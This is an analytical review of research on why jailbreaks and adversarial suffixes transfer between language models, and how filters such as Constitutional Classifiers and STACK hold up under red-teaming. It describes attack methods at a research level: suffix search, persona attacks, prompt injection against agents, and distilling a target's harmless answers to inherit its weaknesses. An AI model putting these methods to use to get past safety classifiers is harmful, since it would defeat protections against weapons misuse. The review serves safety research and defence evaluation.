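One possible explanation for the transfer is that Vicuna is partly a copy of GPT-3.5, the model that proved easiest to attack. Vicuna's developers trained it on answers from ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. Researchers call this kind of copying distillation, and they already knew that attacks on image classifiers transfer better between a model and its distilled copy than between unrelated models. If distillation explains the transfer here, a suffix found on Vicuna is a threat to related models but is little evidence that the rest of the industry's models are vulnerable.

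The researchers proposed testing this by distilling Claude in the same way and checking whether suffixes from the copy worked better on Claude. They took a step toward this by tuning suffixes on Llama models that had learned from Claude's outputs. Those suffixes had the highest average success rate against a group of closed models. But the average doesn't show whether Claude in particular became easier to attack, as the ancestry explanation predicts.

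Ancestry is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Zou and colleagues report no link between Vicuna and either Claude 1 or PaLM 2, yet those two models also answered many of the requests. They suggest that language models trained on similar sources may tend to share such behaviour. That would be worse for the industry, because companies train on much of the same public text and none of them could remove the shared weakness by repairing a filter.

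A filter might still explain Claude 2's low rate of 2.1%, but only if the measurements came from Anthropic's chat interface. The researchers noticed that this interface seemed to screen requests before they reached the model, and often returned nothing. They also noted that the screening did not apply to the API, which developers use to send requests from their own programs. The paper describes setting Claude's sampling options to make its answers repeatable, which people normally do through an API, so the measurements may have come from there.

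The remaining possible explanation is better refusal training. The suffixes worked on 47.9% of requests to Anthropic's Claude 1 and 2.1% of those to Claude 2, and GPT-4 was harder to attack than GPT-3.5. Newer models seemed more robust, but Zou and colleagues warned that this trend might be misleading because Vicuna was trained on output from GPT-3.5. They also got Claude 2 to produce harmful text by adding a manual step to the automatic attack.

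### A challenge from 13 open models

Experiments on closed systems can't separate these explanations, because an outsider sees only the final answer. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) focused on 13 open models partly for this reason. They did not know what filters or system prompts OpenAI used, and OpenAI might have patched its systems against the published attack without telling anyone.

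They repeated the 2023 recipe, tuning three suffixes on each of the original combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco, but scored the results more strictly. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, replaced string matching as the test of whether an answer was harmful. They also subtracted the success rate without the suffix, so that a model that already answered harmful requests was not counted as vulnerable to the attack.

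The suffixes worked on only some models. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, they added nothing on average. Suffixes tuned on Llama-2-7B-Chat did not reliably work on the 13-billion-parameter version, or vice versa. Even tuning suffixes directly on the 13-billion-parameter model raised its rate by an average of only 4 percentage points.

Meade and colleagues attribute the pattern to the type of safety training. The resistant models had all gone through preference optimization, in which a model learns from judgements about which answers are better. The vulnerable ones had mostly learned from example answers alone. To test this more directly, the researchers trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on conversations that included answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The new model gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain requests, almost as few as Llama-2-7B-Chat itself, but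 suffixes tuned on it began to succeed within the first few steps of the search.

This is the study's most useful experiment, because the copy and the original started from the same pretrained weights. Comparisons across the 13 models are weaker, because Meta and Google built most of the resistant ones and may have spent more on safety in ways unrelated to preference optimization. *AnchorRep* (September 2026), a paper on a new defence, found a similar gap between companies. Suffixes tuned directly on the target succeeded on 5% of requests to Llama-3-8B and 77% of requests to a Mistral model, and the paper attributes the difference to Meta's refusal training.

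The results make it more plausible that training protected Claude 2, since open models with no filter showed the same resistance. If training on human preferences protects models, GPT-3.5 should have resisted too, because OpenAI had trained it that way. Yet Meade and colleagues reproduced the successful transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. GPT-3.5 may have been vulnerable to suffixes from Vicuna because Vicuna had learned to imitate it.

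The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Meade and colleagues say that their results don't contradict the 2023 measurements, and that suffixes that can break the resistant models may exist. They object to the claim that suffixes transfer *reliably*, because most runs of the search produced nothing useful and most suffixes failed on most other models. They stopped each search after 24 hours, so an attacker who searched longer or used a better method might have done better.

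### What a successful suffix changes inside a model

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), including Zico Kolter, who had also worked on the 2023 paper, looked for internal properties that predict which suffixes will work in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They tested four open models: Qwen-2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B. For each model, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 results per model. Another Llama model classified the answers, and its labels matched those of human raters 98.65% of the time on a sample.

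Three of the measures they tested use the refusal direction, the direction in a model's activations that Arditi and colleagues had linked to refusing. If v is that direction, a is the model's activation after reading the plain request, and a′ is its activation after reading the request with the suffix, then:

refusal signal = a · v

suffix push = a · v − a′ · v

The refusal signal measures how strongly the plain request activates refusal, and the push measures how much of that activation the suffix takes away. The third measure is the size of the change the suffix causes in all other directions. The researchers put all three into one regression for each model:

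| Measure | Qwen | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Refusal signal of the plain request | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Change in other directions | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

The first three rows give the change in the log-odds of success when a measure rises by one standard deviation. On Llama 3.2, one extra standard deviation of push multiplies the odds by about 3, which would raise a 1% chance of success to just under 3%. On Llama 2, it multiplies them by about 37, which would raise a 1% chance to 27%. Push was the strongest predictor for every model except Vicuna, where the refusal signal of the plain request mattered more. Changes in other directions had a smaller effect, with no consistent sign. The team separately tested similarity in meaning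 between the original request and the new one, and it explained less than 5% of the variation in every model.

These correlations are strong, but the push is almost a measure of the outcome itself. The researchers measured activations at the end of the instruction, just before the model starts its answer, so a large push means the refusal signal has already faded by then. Interventions are a better test of cause, and their effects were much smaller. When the researchers reworded requests to change their refusal signal, the change in signal correlated with the change in attack success at −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2. Both correlations had the predicted sign, but they account for less than 1% and about 3% of the variation.

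In another intervention, the researchers changed the search so that it also rewarded a large push. The success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings and fell below 1.4% at the strongest ones. Rewarding changes in other directions raised the success rate from 1.5% to 2.7%, again at the best setting. An attacker can evidently aim for the push, but doing so did not make a resistant model easy to jailbreak.

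Most of this evidence concerns transfer from one request to another within the same model. The study modelled transfer between models for only one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked fairly often on Qwen, the easier target, and the same measures predicted success. Suffixes from Qwen worked so rarely on Llama 3.2 that the regression found nothing significant. The study explains well how a suffix defeats refusal inside a model, and shows that the explanation lies in the weights. It explains much less about why a suffix from one developer's model should work on another's.

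### Suffixes in 2026

Three years after the original experiment, GPT-3.5 was still the closed model most vulnerable to suffixes from Vicuna. *TAO-Attack* (2026) improved the search method, tuned a universal suffix on Vicuna-7B and reached a success rate of 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were higher than those of earlier methods but still low. None of these targets was a leading model by 2026.

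In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested more recent systems with prompt injections meant to make an AI agent take an unauthorized action. They surrounded the attacker's instruction with random-looking text tuned on the open model Qwen3-4B. They then tried the same text on other models, using only tasks on which the attack had worked against Qwen3-4B. Text tuned to work on many tasks at once succeeded 47.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B and between 22% and 36% of the time on three larger Qwen models. It succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

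Size alone can't explain that drop, because the attack still worked more than a fifth of the time on two of the Qwen models with 235 billion parameters. How closely the models are related is a better explanation, and ancestry also seems to have mattered for Vicuna and GPT-3.5. But suffixes don't always transfer between related models, as the two Llama-2 siblings showed. Even a small change to a model can stop a suffix from working. *Snare* (2026) describes a defence that adds a small set of trained weights to a model, and found that suffixes transferred much less between the original and the adapted version.

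GPT-5 was still vulnerable to automated attacks even though transfer failed. Hofer and colleagues also had a language model write readable injections and revise them based on the target's responses, which required no access to the weights. This worked in only about 5% of attempts against GPT-5, but the version of the attack designed for many tasks succeeded at least once on 30% of the tasks over four runs.

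Readable attacks can also transfer, though again unevenly. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took 40 staged conversations developed as attacks on one open model and replayed them unchanged on closed models. Claude Opus refused 26 outright and Claude Sonnet 25, while each of the OpenAI and Google models refused no more than four. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analysed a public prompt-injection competition and found groups of nearly identical texts that worked across several models and goals. Successful attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when contestants discovered such templates, although the contestants may already have known some of the techniques.

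CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 interview with Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Gray Swan AI, advertises a discussion of jailbreaks found on small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". CyberScoop names no study. The description matches the experiment in the 2023 paper that Fredrikson co-wrote, and the suffix tests of 2026 found little such transfer to newer systems, so it probably refers to the leading models of 2023 rather than current ones.

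The interview also covers a newer method, using reinforcement learning to train AI attackers. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), researchers trained a language model to write prompt injections against one leading model and found that it could also attack models it hadn't been trained against. Such an attacker can write new text for each target, so it can work on two companies' models that react differently to the same string of gibberish, as long as both are open to the same general kinds of persuasion. Blocking the strings it has already used would do little to stop it.

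## What predicted transfer between twenty open-weight models

The suffix experiments showed that an attack built on one model sometimes works on another, but left unclear what the two models must have in common. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied this question with a much wider range of jailbreaks and 20 open-weight chat models: seven from Meta's Llama 3 series, seven from Google's Gemma series and six from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 series. The models ranged from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Each can be the source of a jailbreak that targets any of the other 19, which gives 380 ordered pairs.

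The jailbreaks came from StrongREJECT, a public test collection that applies 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests, giving 10,329 inputs. The strategies include personas, encodings, persuasive rewordings and suffixes. The researchers drew ten answers to every input from every model, about two million in total. Because every model received the same inputs, the researchers could check, for each pair of models, whether the inputs that worked on one also worked on the other.

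### Scoring a jailbreak

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0, for a refusal or a useless reply, to 1, for specific and convincing help with the harmful request. Angell and colleagues then computed two numbers for each input and model:

jailbreak strength = mean of the ten scores

jailbreak success = highest of the ten scores

A target counted as jailbroken if the highest score reached 0.5, because an attacker needs only one good answer. An input that draws nine refusals and a single answer scoring 0.9 therefore counts as a success, even though its strength is only 0.09. Ten vague answers scoring 0.4 each would give an input a strength of 0.4, but it would count as a failure.

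For nearly one input in five, the scores of the ten answers ranged from 0 to 1, so the same text produced both a complete failure and a fully harmful answer. A test that draws only one answer would record such an input as a success or a failure by luck. In a talk about the study, Angell (2026) said that even ten answers are far too few, because a widely used model will eventually give answers that have a one-in-a-million chance.

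### Measuring how alike two models are

Comparing two models' activations number by number doesn't work, because the models may use lists of different lengths and arrange the same information differently. The researchers instead compared which texts each model represents as close together. They gave every model 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the last token, four-fifths of the way through its layers. For each instruction, they found the 100 others with the nearest activations and drew a link to each. Similarity is the overlap between two models' sets of links:

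similarity = links found in both models ÷ links found in at least one

A toy example with four instructions and one neighbour each shows how this works.

| Instruction | Nearest neighbour in model A | Nearest neighbour in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Cake recipe | Cake recipe |
| Cake recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Sorting program | Spreadsheet formula | Spreadsheet formula |
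| Spreadsheet formula | Sorting program | Cake recipe |

Models A and B share three links, and each has one link that the other lacks. That makes five different links, so their similarity is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6.

In the real study, two models that arranged the instructions at random would share about one neighbour in 100 and score about 0.005. A score of 0.5 means two models share about 67 of every 100 neighbours, and few pairs scored higher.

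Angell and colleagues measured similarity on harmless instructions, since two models given harmful ones might have looked alike merely because both refused. They chose the layer four-fifths of the way through each model because similarity at that depth predicted transfer best, so they partly fitted the measure to the result it was supposed to predict.

### The 380 pairs

For each pair of models, the researchers used a standard statistic, the AUROC, to measure how well an input's strength on the source predicted its success on the target. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen input that jailbroke the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen input that didn't. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect prediction. The researchers averaged the AUROCs for the two directions of each pair, which left 190 pairs.

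No pair with high similarity had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs also had high values. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the relation was tighter and roughly linear. Angell and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect grows with scale, in keeping with the platonic representation hypothesis that different models converge on the same internal picture of the world. If they are right, companies' models will share more jailbreaks as the models improve. But only six of the 20 models are that large, making 15 distinct pairs, and three of the six are 70-billion-parameter Llamas. This is too little evidence to support a general claim about scale.

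A high AUROC also doesn't mean that jailbreaks transfer often, because it measures ranking, not frequency. If only ten of the 10,329 inputs jailbreak the target, and those ten are the strongest on the source, the AUROC is a perfect 1, even if hundreds of other inputs that worked on the source failed on the target. In his talk, Angell described the success rates in the study as "actually pretty low" and called the correlation with similarity loose.

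Some of the agreement must also come from the jailbreaks themselves rather than from similarity between the models. Angell reported that persona attacks and persuasive rewordings worked best across models, while ciphers often garbled a request so badly that the model couldn't give a useful answer. That ranking would tend to hold for any two models, which may be why some dissimilar pairs scored well. He added that suffixes transferred less than claimed in the 2023 paper, which agrees with Meade and colleagues' results.

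### Training one model on another's harmless answers

Similar models usually have much else in common, including their developer, so the correlation can't show that similarity causes transfer. Angell and colleagues therefore tried to change the similarity directly, by distillation. They chose a target model as the teacher and a source model from a different family as the student, then trained the student to reproduce the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also included 5,120 refusals that the student had written to plainly harmful requests. Without those, Angell said, the training destroyed the student's refusals completely. The teacher received no harmful requests at this stage.

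Similarity rose in all three pairs tested. When Qwen-2.5 14B learned from Gemma-2 27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours out of 100 to about 59. It rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs, where Qwen-2.5 7B learned from Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-3.2 3B learned from Qwen-2.5 7B.

Transfer rose too. The researchers selected the ready-made jailbreaks that met a minimum strength against the student and averaged their success scores on the teacher. The average rose for every pair at every minimum they tried, from 0.5 to 0.9. Angell called these gains "a little bit marginal", though they were larger for the biggest pair. The researchers then tuned new suffixes on each student before and after its training, and the suffixes from the trained students always transferred better. This improvement was marginal for the smallest pair but grew with model size,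 to almost 50% and then more, according to Angell.

This is stronger evidence than the correlation because only the extra training differed. The teacher stayed the same, as did the student's developer, architecture and pretraining. The experiment is also close to the test Zou and colleagues proposed for Claude, and its result makes their ancestry explanation for Vicuna and GPT-3.5 more plausible.

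It is not entirely clear why the rates rose. The study reports no comparison with students trained on a third model's answers, so part of the gain might come from extra training of any kind. The rate for the ready-made jailbreaks can also rise without the student acquiring any new weakness. Suppose 100 inputs are strong against a student and 40 of them work on the teacher, a transfer rate of 40%. If the student then learns to resist 30 inputs that the teacher already resisted, 40 of the remaining 70 transfer, or 57%.

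Something like this happened with at least one jailbreak. A well-known persona attack had an average strength of almost 0.9 against Qwen-2.5 7B and was much weaker against Llama-3.1 8B. After training on Llama's harmless answers, Qwen began to resist the attack too. Angell presented this single case as a striking example, not a general result. Still, inputs built on that persona would have dropped out of the "strong" group, raising the transfer rate for the rest. The results with new suffixes are more convincing because the researchers made fresh attacks on each version of the student.

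Even on a cautious reading, harmless answers contain information about a model's weaknesses. An attacker could collect these answers without sending any request that the target's monitoring would flag. A company that trains its model on answers from a competitor's model may also give it some of that model's vulnerabilities or, as with Qwen and the persona attack, some of its resistance.

### Attacks on text and attacks on activations

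Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) approached the same question in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, starting from a case where transfer fails. Vision-language models accept pictures as well as text, and an attacker can tune a picture's pixels until it works as a jailbreak. Schaeffer and others had tested over 40 such models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* and found that these pictures almost never worked on a model they weren't tuned for.

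Gupta and colleagues explain this by where the attack acts. They argue that attacks on the input can transfer, while attacks on representations transfer only if the two models arrange their activations in the same way. Every language model reads the same text, but each of the vision-language models they studied has its own adapter, which turns a picture into activations for the language model. Tuning a picture is therefore much like tampering with one model's activations.

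They prove this for a simple case. Let network A turn an input x into a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and compute its output with readout weights w:

A(x) = w · φ(x)

Network B holds the same information in a different arrangement, given by an invertible matrix Q, and has readout weights that compensate:

B(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

A and B give the same output for every input, so any change to the input that harms A harms B equally. But a disturbance δ added to the representation shifts A's output by w · δ and B's by w · (Qδ), which generally differ. For example, if A keeps the relevant quantity in the first of two numbers and B keeps it in the second, adding 5 to the first number shifts A's output by 5 and leaves B's unchanged.

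If Q is a random rotation, the disturbance that does the most damage to A is as likely to push B the opposite way as the same way. The average size of its effect on B is about √(2/πH) times its effect on A. For Llama 3 8B, which has H = 4,096 numbers in each representation, that is about 1.2% of the effect on A.

Real networks behaved much as the proof predicts. The researchers trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Altered pictures fooled other classifiers nearly as often as the classifiers they were tuned on, but alterations to the inner layers mostly failed to transfer. The team also tuned soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed to a language model in place of words. A soft prompt that jailbroke one model rarely had any effect on independently developed models with representations of the same length. By contrast, text suffixes tuned on two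 vision-language models succeeded on others from 0% to 100% of the time. They seemed to work better on models built around the same language model, while having the same vision component made little difference.

Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama model with three billion parameters on three different datasets and saved versions during training, for a total of 13 models including the original. Soft prompts tuned on one version consistently worked on others. The average cosine similarity between two versions' activations was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Image attacks also transferred when the researchers skipped the adapter and directly tuned the activations that enter the language model.

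*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, the 2026 version of the paper, suggests that mismatched internal connections between a system's parts could be a natural defence. That may help against image attacks, but it does nothing against typed jailbreaks, which enter as ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation and that their soft prompts gave unstable results across runs.

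The proof is a problem for Angell and colleagues' explanation. Their jailbreaks are all text, and text attacks transfer perfectly between A and B because the two networks behave the same way, however differently they arrange their activations. The two papers' experimental results are still compatible, because a rotation leaves every text's nearest neighbours unchanged, so rotated networks would score a perfect 1 on the neighbour measure. But if Q stretches some directions more than others, the neighbours can change and the score can fall while every text attack still transfers. Two models may therefore have the same weaknesses even if their measured similarity is low, as some of the 380 pairs suggest. Distillation doesn't separate the effect of similar answers from that of similar representations, since it makes the student more like the teacher in both.

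### Representations, refusal training and ancestry

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks result from "a more fundamental flaw in contextual representations" and not merely from safety training that fails to generalize. The version published at a 2026 machine-learning conference has a bolder title, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. The conclusion that the flaw lies in the models themselves is secure, because the 20 models had no filters that could have been at fault. It is harder to justify locating the flaw in representations rather than in refusal training.

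An audience member at Angell's talk objected to the causal claim with a counterexample. A Llama model just before refusal training and the same model just after would have almost identical representations of harmless prompts, yet only the later one refuses harmful requests. Angell accepted that one could construct such a counterexample, but replied that harmless prompts make the test harder, so a correlation that still shows up is more impressive. That is a fair defence of the correlation, but it doesn't answer the objection to the causal claim. Meade and colleagues had already shown that two models with the same pretrained weights can differ greatly in their resistance to suffixes, depending on how they learned to refuse.

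Ancestry also complicates the result, because 57 of the 190 distinct pairs are within a single family, and those pairs tended to be the most similar. Angell attributed their similarity to common training data and to developers distilling one model from another. Models in a family may also have learned to refuse from the same examples. Any of these factors could explain the transfer, and Angell himself said that similarity might be only a proxy for the real cause.

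*One Leak Away* (2025) provides more direct evidence about descent. It studied models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B-Chat and trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the original model's representations of jailbreak prompts. The probes were about 75% accurate at predicting whether a jailbreak would transfer to a descendant not seen in training. Much of what determines a descendant's vulnerability is apparently already present in its ancestor.

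Ancestry and similar representations can both explain transfer, since a model inherits its ancestor's representations. But descent alone would keep most jailbreaks within groups of related models, whereas convergence on similar representations would let them transfer between unrelated models too. The 20-model study doesn't show which is right, because even its models from different families aren't fully independent. Meta, Google and Alibaba all train on large amounts of public text, and the distilled students became partial descendants of their teachers. A cleaner test would compare models trained on separate data, or models with the same pretraining but different refusal training.

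There may also be more than one flaw. Chua and colleagues found that persona and code attacks affect a model's harm signal differently, and Angell suspects that researchers have failed to find a single mechanism because several vulnerabilities are involved. However, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, extracted a direction from a model's activations on one type of jailbreak and used it to weaken quite different types, which suggests a common mechanism.

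Angell and colleagues place the flaw in the weights but recommend a fix in the deployment layer. They argue that strengthening a model's internal safeguards can't solve the problem and that developers should put more effort into external classifiers. Their experiments don't establish the claim about safeguards, because they didn't attack a model with strengthened ones, and Qwen's new resistance to the persona attack shows that training can remove at least one vulnerability. The practical advantages they list, such as auditing and upgrading a classifier without retraining the model, support their recommendation better. In his talk, Angell favoured combining classifiers with filtered pretraining data and further safety training.

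### Small models as an early warning

If the same jailbreaks work on different models, a provider can use a small model to test a request before a larger one answers it. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) built such a filter in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*. They generated 30,000 jailbreak prompts against three large open models, from Meta, Alibaba and Microsoft, then tried them on six small models with 125 million to one billion parameters.

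Transfer rates depended on the attack. Suffixes transferred at rates of up to 88% to the most susceptible small models, although two newer small models were much less affected. Prompts from AutoDAN, a program that repeatedly varies readable text and keeps the most effective versions, transferred at a rate of at most 53%, and most rates were below 20%.

These figures probably overstate how much the models' weaknesses have in common. One of the two most susceptible small models, OPT-125M, is a plain text predictor that never had refusal training, so it has no safeguard for a jailbreak to defeat. The researchers compared jailbreaks with harmless prompts, but not with undisguised harmful requests, which OPT-125M might have continued just as readily. The safety classifier that judged the answers could also flag useless text. For example, one answer that the researchers present as a successful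 transfer rambles about a giant bot that might try to kill its author.

The small model generates 20 draft answers, which don't need to be useful or even coherent. A version of Meta's Llama Guard then reads each draft together with the original request. If it flags more than 15% of the drafts, the large model never receives the request. A harmless request almost never leads to an unsafe draft, so even a few unsafe drafts are a warning sign.

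Cai and colleagues compared this with two simpler uses of the same classifier. Checking the drafts reduced the share of attacks that got through by an average of 32.4% compared with checking the request alone. The reduction was 57% for suffixes and about 8% for AutoDAN prompts. The average reduction was 17.4% compared with checking the large model's finished answer, but the standard deviation was 44.7%, so the drafts probably did worse in some combinations. Checking the drafts took at most 1.4 seconds to catch an attack, while waiting for the large model's answer could take more than five minutes on the researchers' hardware. All three methods let through about 98% of harmless requests.

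The method depends on the small model responding to a jailbreak in roughly the way the large one does. That could fail with encoded requests like those Wei and colleagues used, which GPT-4 could read and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't. A draft model with 125 million parameters would understand even less, and its harmless nonsense might give the filter nothing to flag. Cai and colleagues argue that differences in vocabulary make it hard to design a prompt that defeats the large model and slips past the small one, but such a wide capability gap may make this much easier.

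## Constitutional Classifiers and what filters around a model change

Cai and colleagues' draft-model filter was a research prototype. Anthropic has used safety classifiers to guard some of its commercial models since 2025. Its published tests of the same model with and without the classifiers isolate the effect of the deployment layer.

### From written rules to two classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic makes these filters. The process starts with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what the classifiers should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the allowed categories include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and the blocked ones include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the allowed categories, the classifiers would refuse too many harmless questions on the same subject.

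Language models then turn the rules into training examples. The researchers use a helpful-only model, which has no refusal training, to write requests in every category along with harmful and harmless answers. They translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and use a model to generate new attacks. They also add a large pool of ordinary harmless text. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without altering the model they protect.

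Both classifiers are themselves fine-tuned language models. The input classifier reads the whole request before the model answers. The output classifier works while the model is writing, and after each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If pᵢ is its estimate after token i, the system stops the answer at token t when:

max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ) > threshold

The rule uses the highest estimate so far because the decision to stop is final. If the estimate crosses the threshold at token 50, the user never sees token 51, even if the rest of the answer would have been harmless. The output classifier therefore has to keep its estimate low through harmless passages that sound alarming, and its training increasingly rewards it for doing so.

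### A strict prototype under attack

For the first large test, Anthropic put prototype classifiers around Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that drew detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if a language model rated it at least half as detailed as a helpful-only model's answer. About 183 people actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the test (90% confidence interval about 3,200 to 7,400).

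None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report answered more than five.

The defence was impressive, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for a product anyone could sell. One report at first seemed to be a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a programming error that let participants receive some text after the output classifier had flagged it. That failure was clearly in the deployment layer, because the classifier had correctly flagged the text and the surrounding software didn't withhold it.

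Sharma and colleagues also ran a random sample of the participants' prompts through four versions of the system:

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

In terms of the success formula, the input classifier let through about one in seven of the attacks that would have worked on the model, and the output classifier missed about one in four of those. Refusal training seems to have added almost nothing, but the sample is biased against it. The prompts came from people who were trying to beat a model with refusal training, and many had reworded the questions to sound innocent. The rewording probably also explains the low rate for the helpful-only model, which often answered a question that was no longer dangerous.

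### A usable version and a public challenge

The researchers then built a less strict version of the classifiers that needed less compute, using the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and rules about chemical weapons. They tested it with automatically generated jailbreaks, including kinds absent from the classifiers' training data. The success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. The 86% is much higher than the 14% in the earlier comparison because the researchers kept only prompts that worked on a helpful-only model and counted less detailed answers as successes.

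The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. Running the classifiers increased the compute needed to produce answers by 23.7%.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a system of this kind for a week. According to its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got through all eight, all of them in the last two days. Anthropic accepted one participant's technique as a universal jailbreak and considered another's borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

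Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack would be. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker without expertise would have to find out by following the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not investigate people who kept triggering them. Both points are reasonable, although a real attacker may have much longer than a week. The 3,700 hours are the total for all participants, so they don't show how long the successful ones needed.

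### An open version for outsiders

Anthropic wrote the rules, trained the classifiers and judged the attacks, and outsiders can't inspect the system. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, built an open counterpart. The team, from FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), put an input filter and an output filter around the open-weight model Qwen3-14B. If m(q) is the model's answer to request q, and f and g are the harm scores from the two filters, the user receives:

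m(q) if f(q) < t₁ and g(m(q)) < t₂, and otherwise nothing

The thresholds t₁ and t₂ determine how strict the filters are. The model may still write a harmful answer, and the filters only control whether the user sees it.

The choice of filter made a great difference. The team tested several published safety classifiers against three kinds of attack, and many performed poorly. The best was ShieldGemma, which its developers had fine-tuned from the general-purpose model Gemma 2. But Gemma 2 itself did better when the team just put a few examples in its prompt. With Gemma 2 as the filter, none of the three attacks succeeded on ClearHarm, a collection of requests with no plausible innocent use.

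These conditions favoured the defender. The researchers set every system to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which they describe as impractical for most products, and the three attacks were not designed to evade filters. An attack the team designed for layered filters succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests.

Most of the published classifiers were especially easy to get past on ClearHarm, even though its requests are more harmful than those in StrongREJECT, the broader collection that Angell and colleagues used. Gemma 2, however, did worse on StrongREJECT. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that persuasive rewording worked on StrongREJECT because many of its requests have legitimate uses, so both the request and the answer could seem innocent, as with Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing emails.

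### Cheaper and stronger classifiers in 2026

Anthropic's further tests found a weakness in judging requests and answers separately, because some answers look harmful only next to the request that prompted them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which keeps checking the answer in the context of the request. The exchange classifier was harder to get past but cost about 50% more to run.

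To save compute, a lighter classifier screens conversations first and passes only suspicious ones to the stronger classifier. This first stage can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself. In the final system, it is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's activations, and it sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs by how often red-teamers, whom the company pays to look for weaknesses, found a high-risk vulnerability. A vulnerability was high-risk if an attack got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

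| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost of the safeguards | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system had the lowest rate of discoveries per attempt, but that rate is based on a single discovery in 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours of work. At the previous generation's rate, that many attempts would produce about four discoveries on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by luck. The three newer designs together are stronger evidence of improvement, with eight discoveries in 993,000 attempts. Even that comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic changed the prizes and some of the questions between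 tests.

No red-teamer found a universal jailbreak for the final system, where "universal" meant getting answers to all eight questions at half the detail. Participants in the bounty programme had also found none by that standard for the previous design, which used two classifiers in sequence. However, experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that design, using automated tools and substantial effort. Failure to find a universal jailbreak in a bounty programme is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

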